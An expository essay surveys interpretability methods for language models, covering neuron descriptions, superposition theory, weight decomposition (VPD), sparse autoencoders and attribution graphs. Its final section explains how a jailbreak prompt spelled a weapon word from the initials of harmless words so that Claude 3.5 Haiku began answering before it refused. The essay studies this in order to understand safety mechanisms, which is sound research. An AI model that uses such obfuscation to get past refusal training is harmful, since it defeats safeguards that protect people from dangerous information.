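The essay also offers a reason why neurons might look polysemantic without being arbitrary mixtures. During training, a neuron starts to detect new things related to what it already detects, a process Cammarata calls "recursive generalization". The things it ends up detecting can look unrelated, even though each step makes sense. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

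Cammarata also reinterprets the original evidence for superposition, which came from the image model InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car detector that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car among them for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had been interpretable, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. This is good evidence that poor architecture can make neurons hard to interpret, but weaker evidence about language models, which have many more things to represent. Cammarata presents the overall claim as a working hypothesis.

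### Reading what a neuron writes

A description of when a neuron fires covers only its input. To understand the neuron's effect, we also need to know how the rest of the model uses its output vector w. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens for this purpose. It turns a vector inside a model into a ranked list of words.

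Suppose someone adds a small amount of a vector to the stream halfway through the model. The later layers pass the change on to the final layer, where a fixed matrix, W_U, converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some words become more likely and others less. For small changes this effect is approximately linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, can describe it. But the effect in any one text depends on the subject of that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the matrix over a thousand prompts:

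J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ, rescaling it and multiplying by W_U gives the words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later.

The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the noise to positions in the text that distort the average. Their version of the lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and learns weights that mostly discard the bad clusters.

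In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) applied the lens to the output vectors of neurons. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but its output does one thing. It promotes "John" only at its negative pole, and an automatic description of when it fires did not mention the word.

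In their samples, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This would make a list of neurons much more useful, because the entry for a neuron in layer 10 would still be valid when layer 25 uses that neuron's output. The result is slightly surprising, since Gurnee and colleagues designed their lens to correct for changes in representation between layers. Perhaps those changes are modest except near the beginning and end of the model.

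The label "John" is correct, but an inspector learns very little from it. The same neuron helps the model recall a hacking tool and a book of the Bible, and neither its output nor its activity alone shows which one the model is recalling.

### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9%, rather than fixing the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they run all their neurons on every token rather than only those in selected experts.

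In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about twenty times as many.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
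| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both trends are real, and which one matters depends on the purpose. The falling share is reassuring if the question is whether a typical neuron is idle on a typical token, but anyone who wants to follow how a model produces an answer has to deal with the rising number.

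The study also corrects the figure for Qwen3.6. The model has a shared expert that runs for every token, alongside the experts selected for each token, and Goodfire's test left the shared expert untouched. With it included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. By ranking all the neurons together, inneratom-ai reduced this to 12% at the same loss.

Expert neurons may also seem more selective than they are, because the model's router sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. If an expert receives mostly one kind of token, its neurons will seem selective regardless of what they compute. In two models with experts, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own router made the neurons look almost as selective. Qwen3.6 may be different, since its choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, but inneratom-ai has not yet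 run this check on it.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another critic, writing as testingthewaters (2026), objects to the choice of texts. They point out that interpretability was meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on familiar text prove little. They ask for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Jailbreaks seem the most relevant here, because a dangerous capability that safety training has suppressed might appear only on such prompts, and a description written from ordinary documents may not cover what the neurons do then.

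### Computing with shared neurons

Whether neurons can be readable in principle depends partly on how much a network gains by sharing them among features. The triangle of three features in two dimensions only stored its features, but a network also has to compute new features from old ones, which is harder in superposition.

Suppose a layer must report, for every pair of yes-or-no features, whether both are present. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. For features A and B, the neuron computes A + B − 1 and turns negative results into zero, so it gives 1 only if both are present. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that far fewer neurons can be enough if only a few features are present at a time. Their construction has two steps:

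1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, and let it add up those that are present and subtract 1. The neuron is then active whenever at least two features in its subset are present.
2. To find out whether A and B are both present, average all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

Suppose ten neurons have both A and B in their subsets. If only A and B are present, each neuron outputs 1, so the average is 1. If only A and C are present, the answer should be 0. But if one of the ten neurons also has C in its subset, that neuron outputs 1 and the other nine output 0, so the average is 0.1. A cutoff at 0.5 still gives the right answer, but the 0.1 is noise, and it increases when more features are present.

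With the number of simultaneous features fixed, the noise falls roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of neurons, so halving the noise takes about four times as many neurons. The total number of features matters only through its logarithm, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, that the formula contains the eighth power of that logarithm. For a million features this factor is about 25 billion, so the theorem gives no practical estimate for networks of realistic size.

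The scheme needs more neurons and more layers in a deep network. If the input features are in superposition, the number of neurons must grow roughly with the square root of the number of features. Noise also builds up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues follow each computing layer with one that cleans up the signal, which doubles the depth. With these additions, a network d neurons wide can imitate a circuit about d^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors. For example, a network with 1,000 neurons per layer could imitate a circuit about 32,000 logic gates wide.

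Shi and colleagues also cite an upper limit, from work by Adler and Shavit, on how many chosen features a layer can compute. A layer with m inputs and m neurons has m² weights. Specifying an arbitrary ordered list of n output features takes about n log n bits, so if each weight holds only a few bits, n cannot grow faster than m²/log m. Although the layer could store exponentially many features, it cannot compute that many arbitrarily chosen new ones. The limit doesn't apply to the all-pairs scheme, which always computes the same complete set of pairs, so the weights don't have to encode which pairs are wanted.

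If language models worked like the all-pairs scheme, a list of neuron descriptions would be nearly useless, since each neuron would respond to any two features from a random collection. But training may not find suitable weights, even though they have been proven to exist. Shi and colleagues recount experiments on this question. Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a simple function to each of 100 features, and the trained network outperformed one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the advantage came from an accidental mixing of the features in the task and vanished when they removed the mixing.

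Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on a clean version of the task. With the usual squared-error objective, the network again handled only half the features. When they penalised large errors more heavily, it learned to share neurons among features. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. Small networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but the training objective affects whether they do.

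*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that real transformers probably use superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. The stream needs compression much more, because the neurons of every layer write into it. Using superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites results from a method that splits a network's weights into simple pieces. It found fewer active MLP pieces than there were neurons. The forecast seems reasonable and would reconcile much of Goodfire's evidence with the older theory, but it relies on small models and general arguments.

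Even if the neurons were readable, superposition in the residual stream would make their connections hard to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two components which never act together can still have a large weight between them, because they share a crowded stream. An inspector could mistake that weight for part of a mechanism. Probes are no more reliable, since Hänni and colleagues proved that even wide layers with random weights make every pair of features readable.

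### The objection from complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that studying small parts can work at all. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron. They see language models as similar complex systems, whose behaviour emerges from countless weak interactions. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain its behaviour, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same work. A short explanation also has to leave out exceptions, and they argue that the risks often lie in those exceptions.

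They add that this approach has a poor record. In one study of the language model BERT, a neuron's apparent meaning disappeared when researchers switched to a different set of texts. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components for one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the group performed worse when the question format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, and they note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers.

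This is a strong argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but it is less convincing about individual abilities. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. If that behaviour came from countless weak interactions, 100 neurons should not have been enough to control it. An explanation also doesn't have to be short enough for a person to remember, because AI agents can now write neuron descriptions and search through them.

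The point about exceptions still holds, because grammatical agreement is among the most regular parts of language. Goodfire's descriptions work best for strong activations on ordinary text, and the jailbreaks and strange tokens that testingthewaters wants to see are the kind of exceptions Hendrycks and Hiscott mean.

### From a list of neurons to an ability

If every neuron in a model had a short, accurate description, an inspector could search the descriptions for words such as "exploit" or "pathogen", and this would probably be worth doing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by what activates them and what they write, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden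 behaviours in fine-tuned models.

But a neuron that fires on text about malware shows only that the model recognises the subject, which a model that refuses every request for malware must also do. To write working malware, a model also has to produce correct code, keep track of what the code does to memory and detect when an attempt has failed. The neurons for these skills would have the same labels in a harmless programming assistant. The labels may also be too narrow, as with Llama's addition neurons, which the model also uses to work out dates.

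The length of the list is another difficulty. Describing the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token, at ten words each, would take nearly three million words. An AI agent could read that much, but it would still have to work out which neurons act together, and there are about 41 billion possible pairs, not counting larger groups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for such groups automatically, but it reports behaviours at the level of individual tokens, which are much simpler than planning an attack.

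An inspector also cannot safely work out what parts do together by adding up their separate descriptions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two steering vectors that each made a model perform one task, but whose sum made it perform an unrelated one. Hewitt looked for vectors with this property, so neurons may rarely combine this way. Still, an inspector with accurate descriptions of both vectors could not have predicted their combined effect, and the same problem affects methods that study patterns across many neurons.

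Neuron descriptions are more useful when the model is doing the task. A researcher can then trace which neurons contributed most to the answer, read a few hundred descriptions instead of a few hundred thousand, and switch those neurons off together to check whether the ability depends on them. But researchers have no prompt to start from if nobody suspects the capability.

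## A small language model decomposed by its weights

An inspector who has no suspicious prompt to start from can still examine the weights, which must contain every capability of the model. Some researchers therefore try to decompose the weights directly, without assuming that the parts will match neurons, heads or layers.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) split the weights of toy networks into pieces that add up to the original weights, chosen so that each input needs as few pieces as possible. The method required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with a more practical one. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended that method to transformers and identified pieces of GPT-2-small for concepts such as golf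 and basketball. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, the first method in this line to decompose a whole language model.

### Two ways to split a matrix

A weight matrix turns one vector into another. The simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, measures its input x along one direction, v, and outputs a multiple of a fixed vector, u, given by (v · x)u. VPD writes every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents.

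For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) is the sum of two rank-one matrices:

- A reads (1, 1) and writes (2, 1), so its rows are (2, 2) and (1, 1).
- B reads (1, −1) and writes (1, −1), so its rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Splitting W by columns also works. In that case C reads (1, 0) and writes (3, 0), while D reads (0, 1) and writes (1, 2). The two splits behave differently on actual inputs:

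| Input | Output of W | From A | From B | From C | From D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (3, 0) | (−1, −2) |

If W only receives these two inputs, A and B are the better split, because each input needs one piece instead of two. C and D follow the coordinate axes, as neurons do, and make each computation look more spread out than it is. The best split therefore depends on the inputs as well as the matrix. VPD also allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms in superposition.

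### Removing pieces in the most damaging combination

A model does not need all its knowledge at once. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* mentions the fact that Paris is the capital of France. On prompts that don't involve this fact, removing it from the weights should leave the model's predictions unchanged. VPD looks for pieces with this property by training the subcomponents together with a second network, which predicts where each one matters:

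1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder that makes the total exact. A penalty keeps the remainder small.
2. Run the model on ordinary text. At every token, the second network reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance, g, from 0 (the model can do without it here) to 1 (it cannot).
3. Weaken or remove the unimportant subcomponents. Each one keeps a share m = g + (1 − g)r of its strength, where r is a number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g is 0, its strength can be anything from nothing to full.
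4. Choose the values of r in two ways, once at random and once with an optimiser that searches for the values that change the model's output most.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network so that the output changes as little as possible while the importances stay low. An extra penalty on subcomponents that matter often encourages the method to split any piece that does two unrelated jobs.

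The search in step 4 is the adversarial part, and it can catch faults that a test would miss if it removed all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose a faulty decomposition of the small matrix W contains two extra pieces, E and −E, where E reads (1, 0) and writes (5, 0). They cancel, so the four pieces still add up to W. On the input (1, 1), the decomposition marks only A as important. Removing B, E and −E together leaves the correct output, (4, 2). But removing −E and keeping E gives (9, 2), so a test that can remove the pieces separately exposes the fault.

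Random removal would detect this error but underestimate it. Keeping a random share of E and of −E gives an average error of about 1.7, compared with 5 in the worst case. With 100 such pairs, the random errors would largely cancel, leaving a typical error of about 20, but the worst combination would give 500. The same problem occurred in practice when Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversarial search. They found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal made the predictions worse than random guessing.

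### Ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, but not the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 ended up in use. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents per token, or 2.1% of those in use.

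They then measured how well the model predicted text with only some of the pieces in place. To make the losses easier to judge, they also reported how much of its original training the model had needed to reach the same loss.

| What remains in the model | Loss | Training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
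| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last figure is respectable by the standards of the field, and slightly higher than in the GPT-4 test described earlier, which replaced the activations of only one layer. But it is not reassuring for anyone who wants to rule out a capability, because the 205 pieces leave out most of what the model gained in the last 88% of its training.

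The main alternatives to VPD are transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using few active features. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method in its usual way, VPD predicted text better for the same number of active parts. This comparison favours VPD because only VPD was trained on the model's final output. When they also trained the transcoders on that output, the best transcoder raised the loss by about 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for VPD.

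However, these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained to imitate each layer given the original model's activations. When these replaced all the layers together, so that each one received the errors of those before it, the loss rose by about 3. With VPD, the loss rose by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. This is probably because a transcoder is a new function that may learn to compensate for particular errors, whereas VPD's pieces are parts of the original weights.

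VPD also avoids feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one broad feature into many narrow ones. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above) as the number available rose eightfold. With transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

Despite this stability, VPD runs with different random starting points find only partly similar subcomponents. The closest matches between the directions that subcomponents read or write had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical and untrained subcomponents score 0.13. Ordinary transcoders for single layers scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, much as the circuit searches described earlier found families of interchangeable circuits. Some subcomponents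 also mix seemingly unrelated concepts, such as one that is active on female names and in scientific text.

Editing a subcomponent gives more direct evidence that it is real. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that is active on the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They left the direction it reads unchanged and replaced the vector it writes with one that promotes the letter "o". With no further training, the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

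They compared this edit with small additions to the same matrix, trained for the same purpose. An addition trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit near emoticons, but more elsewhere. They had also picked a task for which the model happened to have a few dedicated pieces. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, reports that training worked better when restricted to a single subcomponent whose label mentioned only German.

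### Attending to the previous token

An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can attend to. It attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. Language models commonly have a "previous-token head", which attends mainly to the token just before the current one. In this model, head 1 in the second layer is the previous-token head, and it gives that token about 60% of its attention. Someone inspecting the heads one at a time would probably label it as such and not examine it further.

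A subcomponent of the query or key matrix covers all six heads in the layer at once. This makes it possible to write the match between two tokens in head h, before the head turns it into attention, as a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

score_h = Σ aᵢ × M_h(i, j, τ) × bⱼ

Here, aᵢ is how strongly the current token activates query subcomponent i, and bⱼ is how strongly the other token activates key subcomponent j. M_h is how well the two subcomponents' output vectors match in head h when the tokens are τ positions apart. A researcher can delete one pair of subcomponents from the sum and see what changes in every head.

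One pair of subcomponents, query 316 and key 329, accounts for most of the attention to recent tokens. Query 316 matters on 96.7% of tokens and key 329 on 99.8%, and in several heads they match best at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been high. Removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference.

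Head 1 is therefore only the most visible part of the mechanism. Five of the six heads seem to take part, at least weakly, and there is weak evidence that they read mostly different information from the recent tokens. Switching off head 1 alone would leave the others active. To stop the behaviour, an inspector would have to find the shared query piece, which no single head contains.

The label "previous-token head" also leaves out much of what head 1 does. Query subcomponent 316 also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the boundaries of phrases and sentences, in head 1 and in most of the other heads. Some heads attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and another can attend to boundaries much further away.

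Other mechanisms are more concentrated. Query subcomponent 308 responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs, and works mainly in head 3. It pairs with key subcomponents for "it" and "there", which helps the model recognise phrases such as "there is". It also activates strongly on "is" in "she is", but usually has no effect there because no earlier token supplies a matching key. Someone who looked only at its activation would overestimate how often it has an effect.

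### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction with everything else removed, and found six. They form two simple paths. One carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. The same six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

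The six subcomponents do not fully explain the prediction. When an adversary could choose which of the other subcomponents to put back, it brought the probability of "her" below 0.0005. Those other subcomponents include paths that favour other words, which the six cannot suppress. A search that required the prediction to survive adversarial removal kept 150 subcomponents, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. A search that required it to survive only random removal kept 14, which failed as badly as the six.

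In a second example, the full model predicts a closing ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output at the last token lowers this to 0.015. In a reduced model containing only the pieces from the explanation, the same removal leaves the probability close to 1. Someone experimenting on the reduced model would wrongly conclude that this output is irrelevant.

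These failures matter for any claim that no part of a model does a certain thing. Nobody can study every input at once, so an inspector has to explain the model's behaviour one input at a time and combine the results. Suppose the explanation for one input uses a set of pieces S₁, and the explanation for another uses S₂. The explanations combine only if a model containing both sets still gives the right output on both inputs. The adversarial search is meant to ensure this by testing whether the output stays right when some of the pieces left out of an explanation are restored.

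Without this requirement, a decomposition could appear valid without showing how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one with a made-up piece for every training text. Each piece produces the right output on its own text and counts as unimportant everywhere else, and one further piece makes the total equal the original weights. An inspector who read every made-up piece and found none about nerve agents would learn only that no training text was about nerve agents.

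VPD meets the requirement only in part. Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary search for longer and measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original, where 0 means no change:

| Steps of adversarial search | Change in output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |

Long searches can therefore destroy the output by removing only pieces that VPD labels unimportant. Some of this vulnerability is unavoidable. In superposition, idle mechanisms add small amounts of noise that normally cancel, and an adversary can remove only the negative noise so that the positive noise adds up. Demanding complete robustness would then rule out explanations that most people would accept. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to removals that somebody might realistically want to make, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology. That standard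 seems sensible for editing, but it may be too weak for ruling out a capability, since nobody knows in advance how many explanations such a claim will have to combine.

### Larger models and missing data

In a forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, VPD's developers call the general approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. The amount of computation it requires is one reason for doubt. The dimensions they give imply that the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose. Training also used about 13 billion tokens of text and ran the model several times for each batch.

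*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models. A language model was given five texts, four on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it was not, and had to pick the odd one out. It chose correctly 37% of the time for subcomponents from GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

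Their own method links each piece of a matrix to a feature in the activations that switches the piece on or off. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their matrix instead of the output of the whole model. It scored 68%, 62% and 57%. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces linked to a feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

The comparison may be unfair to VPD. Cao and colleagues used the same penalty strengths for all three models, although VPD's developers warn that some of these need careful tuning for each model. They also trained on 2 billion tokens instead of 13 billion. More important for safety, they dropped the requirement that outputs survive arbitrary removals, because it had mixed or harmful effects on their measures. The method that works on an eight-billion-parameter model therefore does not train for the property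 needed to support a claim of absence.

Another difficulty is that each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, whereas a capability such as finding a software flaw would involve many matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping subcomponents into whole mechanisms, but they rarely used it in their analysis. The procedure uses only information about which subcomponents matter on the same token, so it could miss a mechanism whose query and key subcomponents matter on different tokens.

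One reader of the forum post objected that the most worrying mechanisms, such as those for deception, might be active on many tokens, while VPD favours pieces that matter only occasionally. The previous-token pair partly answers this objection, since VPD found it even though it matters on nearly every token. But the pair's function was easy to recognise from the distances at which it works, and a piece that supported planning on every token might be much harder to identify.

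VPD decomposes the model's weights, but it also depends on text, because it learns which pieces matter by running the model on that text. If none of the text makes the model use its knowledge of virology, VPD isn't trained to separate that knowledge from the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a chosen subset of text, which would take less compute and could target a suspected danger. An inspector would still need to suspect the danger and have text that brings it out. Bushnaq and colleagues have not tried this on a dangerous capability, and their model, with 67 million parameters, is unlikely to have one.

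## A harmful word spelled from harmless parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has some knowledge that could help people hurt others, and Anthropic trained it to refuse questions about making weapons. Anthropic's researchers studied it with feature dictionaries, which break up a model's activations rather than its weights, as VPD does. In one case, a prompt spelled "bomb" with the initials of four harmless words and got the model to start answering such a question.

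### Learning a dictionary of features

To rewrite an activation vector x, a sparse autoencoder calculates the strength of each feature, fᵢ, and then the reconstruction, x̂:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The feature reads the direction eᵢ and writes the direction dᵢ, and bᵢ and c are learned offsets. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

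The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

The triangle of three features in a plane shows why the penalty on total strength is necessary. Its three directions add up to zero, so the activations (1, 0) exactly equal both w₁ and 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃. The first version has a total strength of 1 and the second a total of 4, so the penalty steers training toward the first.

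The penalty λf also distorts the result, an effect called shrinkage. If only w₁ is present, with strength s, the recorded strength f that minimises (s − f)² + λf is s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder records a strength of 1 as 0.9 and ignores any feature weaker than 0.1.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each used fewer than 300 features per token on average and accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The largest had 34 million features, of which about 12 million fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers counted the other 65% as dead, although a working feature for a very rare topic might also not fire in a sample of that size.

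### From a list to a graph

An autoencoder lists the features at one point in the model. It doesn't show how one feature produces another, because the MLP layers in between mix them through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders in 2024 as a way to avoid this problem. A transcoder imitates the MLP layer itself, so a researcher can follow the computation from feature to feature.

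Models also seem to spread some features over several layers. Templeton and colleagues suspect that training often doesn't favour one layer over the next, so a feature may end up partly in each. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained cross-layer transcoders, which imitate all the MLP layers together. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

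ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_k→ℓ a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here a_k holds the strengths of the features that read at layer k, D_k→ℓ holds the vectors they write at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the approximation of that layer's MLP output. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer.

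An attribution graph shows how these features led to one particular output token. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which transcoder features are active on each token.
2. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP, so that the totals are exact.
3. Freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the rescaling factors at their values on this prompt. The direct influence of one feature on another is then linear.
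4. Draw an edge between each pair of connected features, with a weight equal to the first feature's activation times the strength of the connection.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that matter least, and group related features by hand.
6. Suppress or boost these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 has a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. Multiplying these gives the edge a weight of 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node 0.3, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.5, and the graph accounts for all of it except the 0.3. Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and cuts the explained share of behaviour by 20%.

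### Four initials that never met

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million features. They first asked the model directly for instructions to make a bomb, and it refused. The word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activated features for making a bomb, which activated features for dangerous requests and then for refusal.

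The disguised prompt asked the model to combine the first letters of four words, explain how to make the result, and answer immediately. The model wrote "BOMB", gave a sentence of information about making one, and then refused to go into detail.

The graph suggests that the model answered without first working out the word or recognizing what the request was. Features for "Babies", the first of the four words, and features for taking initials together activated features for saying a word that starts with B. Other paths handled the other words in parallel. Each path separately raised the probability of the output "BOMB", and the model never combined them into a representation of the word.

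The model's mistakes fit this account. It almost always got the first three letters right, but with about 10% probability it wrote something like "BOMH" or "BOMBO". Lindsey and colleagues were surprised that the features for the final B did not help produce "BOMB".

No feature specific to the whole request was clearly active before the model wrote the word. A feature that responds mostly to making weapons was active on "make one", but it also responds to making other things. The features related to harm were mostly weak until the model had restated the request:

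| Point in the text | Activation, compared with the direct request |
|---|---|
| Just before the answer | Two features for harmful requests or refusals at about 2%, and a less specific one at 30% |
| On "BOMB" | Two features for harmful requests or refusals at about 30% and 10% |
| After "To make a bomb" | Both features for making a bomb at about 80% |

This account may be missing intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, shows in a toy model that these transcoders can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations. The output stays correct, but the intermediate steps disappear from the explanation. This error would produce the kind of picture seen here, in which four separate paths meet only at the output.

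Two observations count against that explanation. In a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues traced how initials formed the acronym "DAG" and found features for "say DA" that depended on two of the words, so the method can detect joined letters. The misspellings also don't depend on the transcoder, and they are easier to explain if the model chooses the letters separately. The account is probably broadly right, though the graph can't rule out a weak representation of the whole word.

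The model still didn't refuse immediately after "BOMB" appeared in the text. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it had not connected the bomb with the instruction to make one. To test this, they artificially activated a feature for making a bomb on the word "BOMB", at ten times the strength it later reached. This activated the features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general had much less effect, raising the probability of a refusal from almost zero to at most 6%.

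The model wrote "To make a bomb" mainly by copying and following grammar, and the features for making a bomb became active only afterward. The model continued with the information anyway, then refused at the start of the next sentence. Features for the beginning of a sentence seemed to help trigger the refusal. When the researchers asked the model to leave out punctuation, it complied for somewhat longer.

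The prompt scattered the request, but the knowledge needed to answer it was in the model throughout. Someone looking for a "bomb" feature while the model read the prompt would have found nothing useful, whereas anyone reading the answer would have seen the word immediately.

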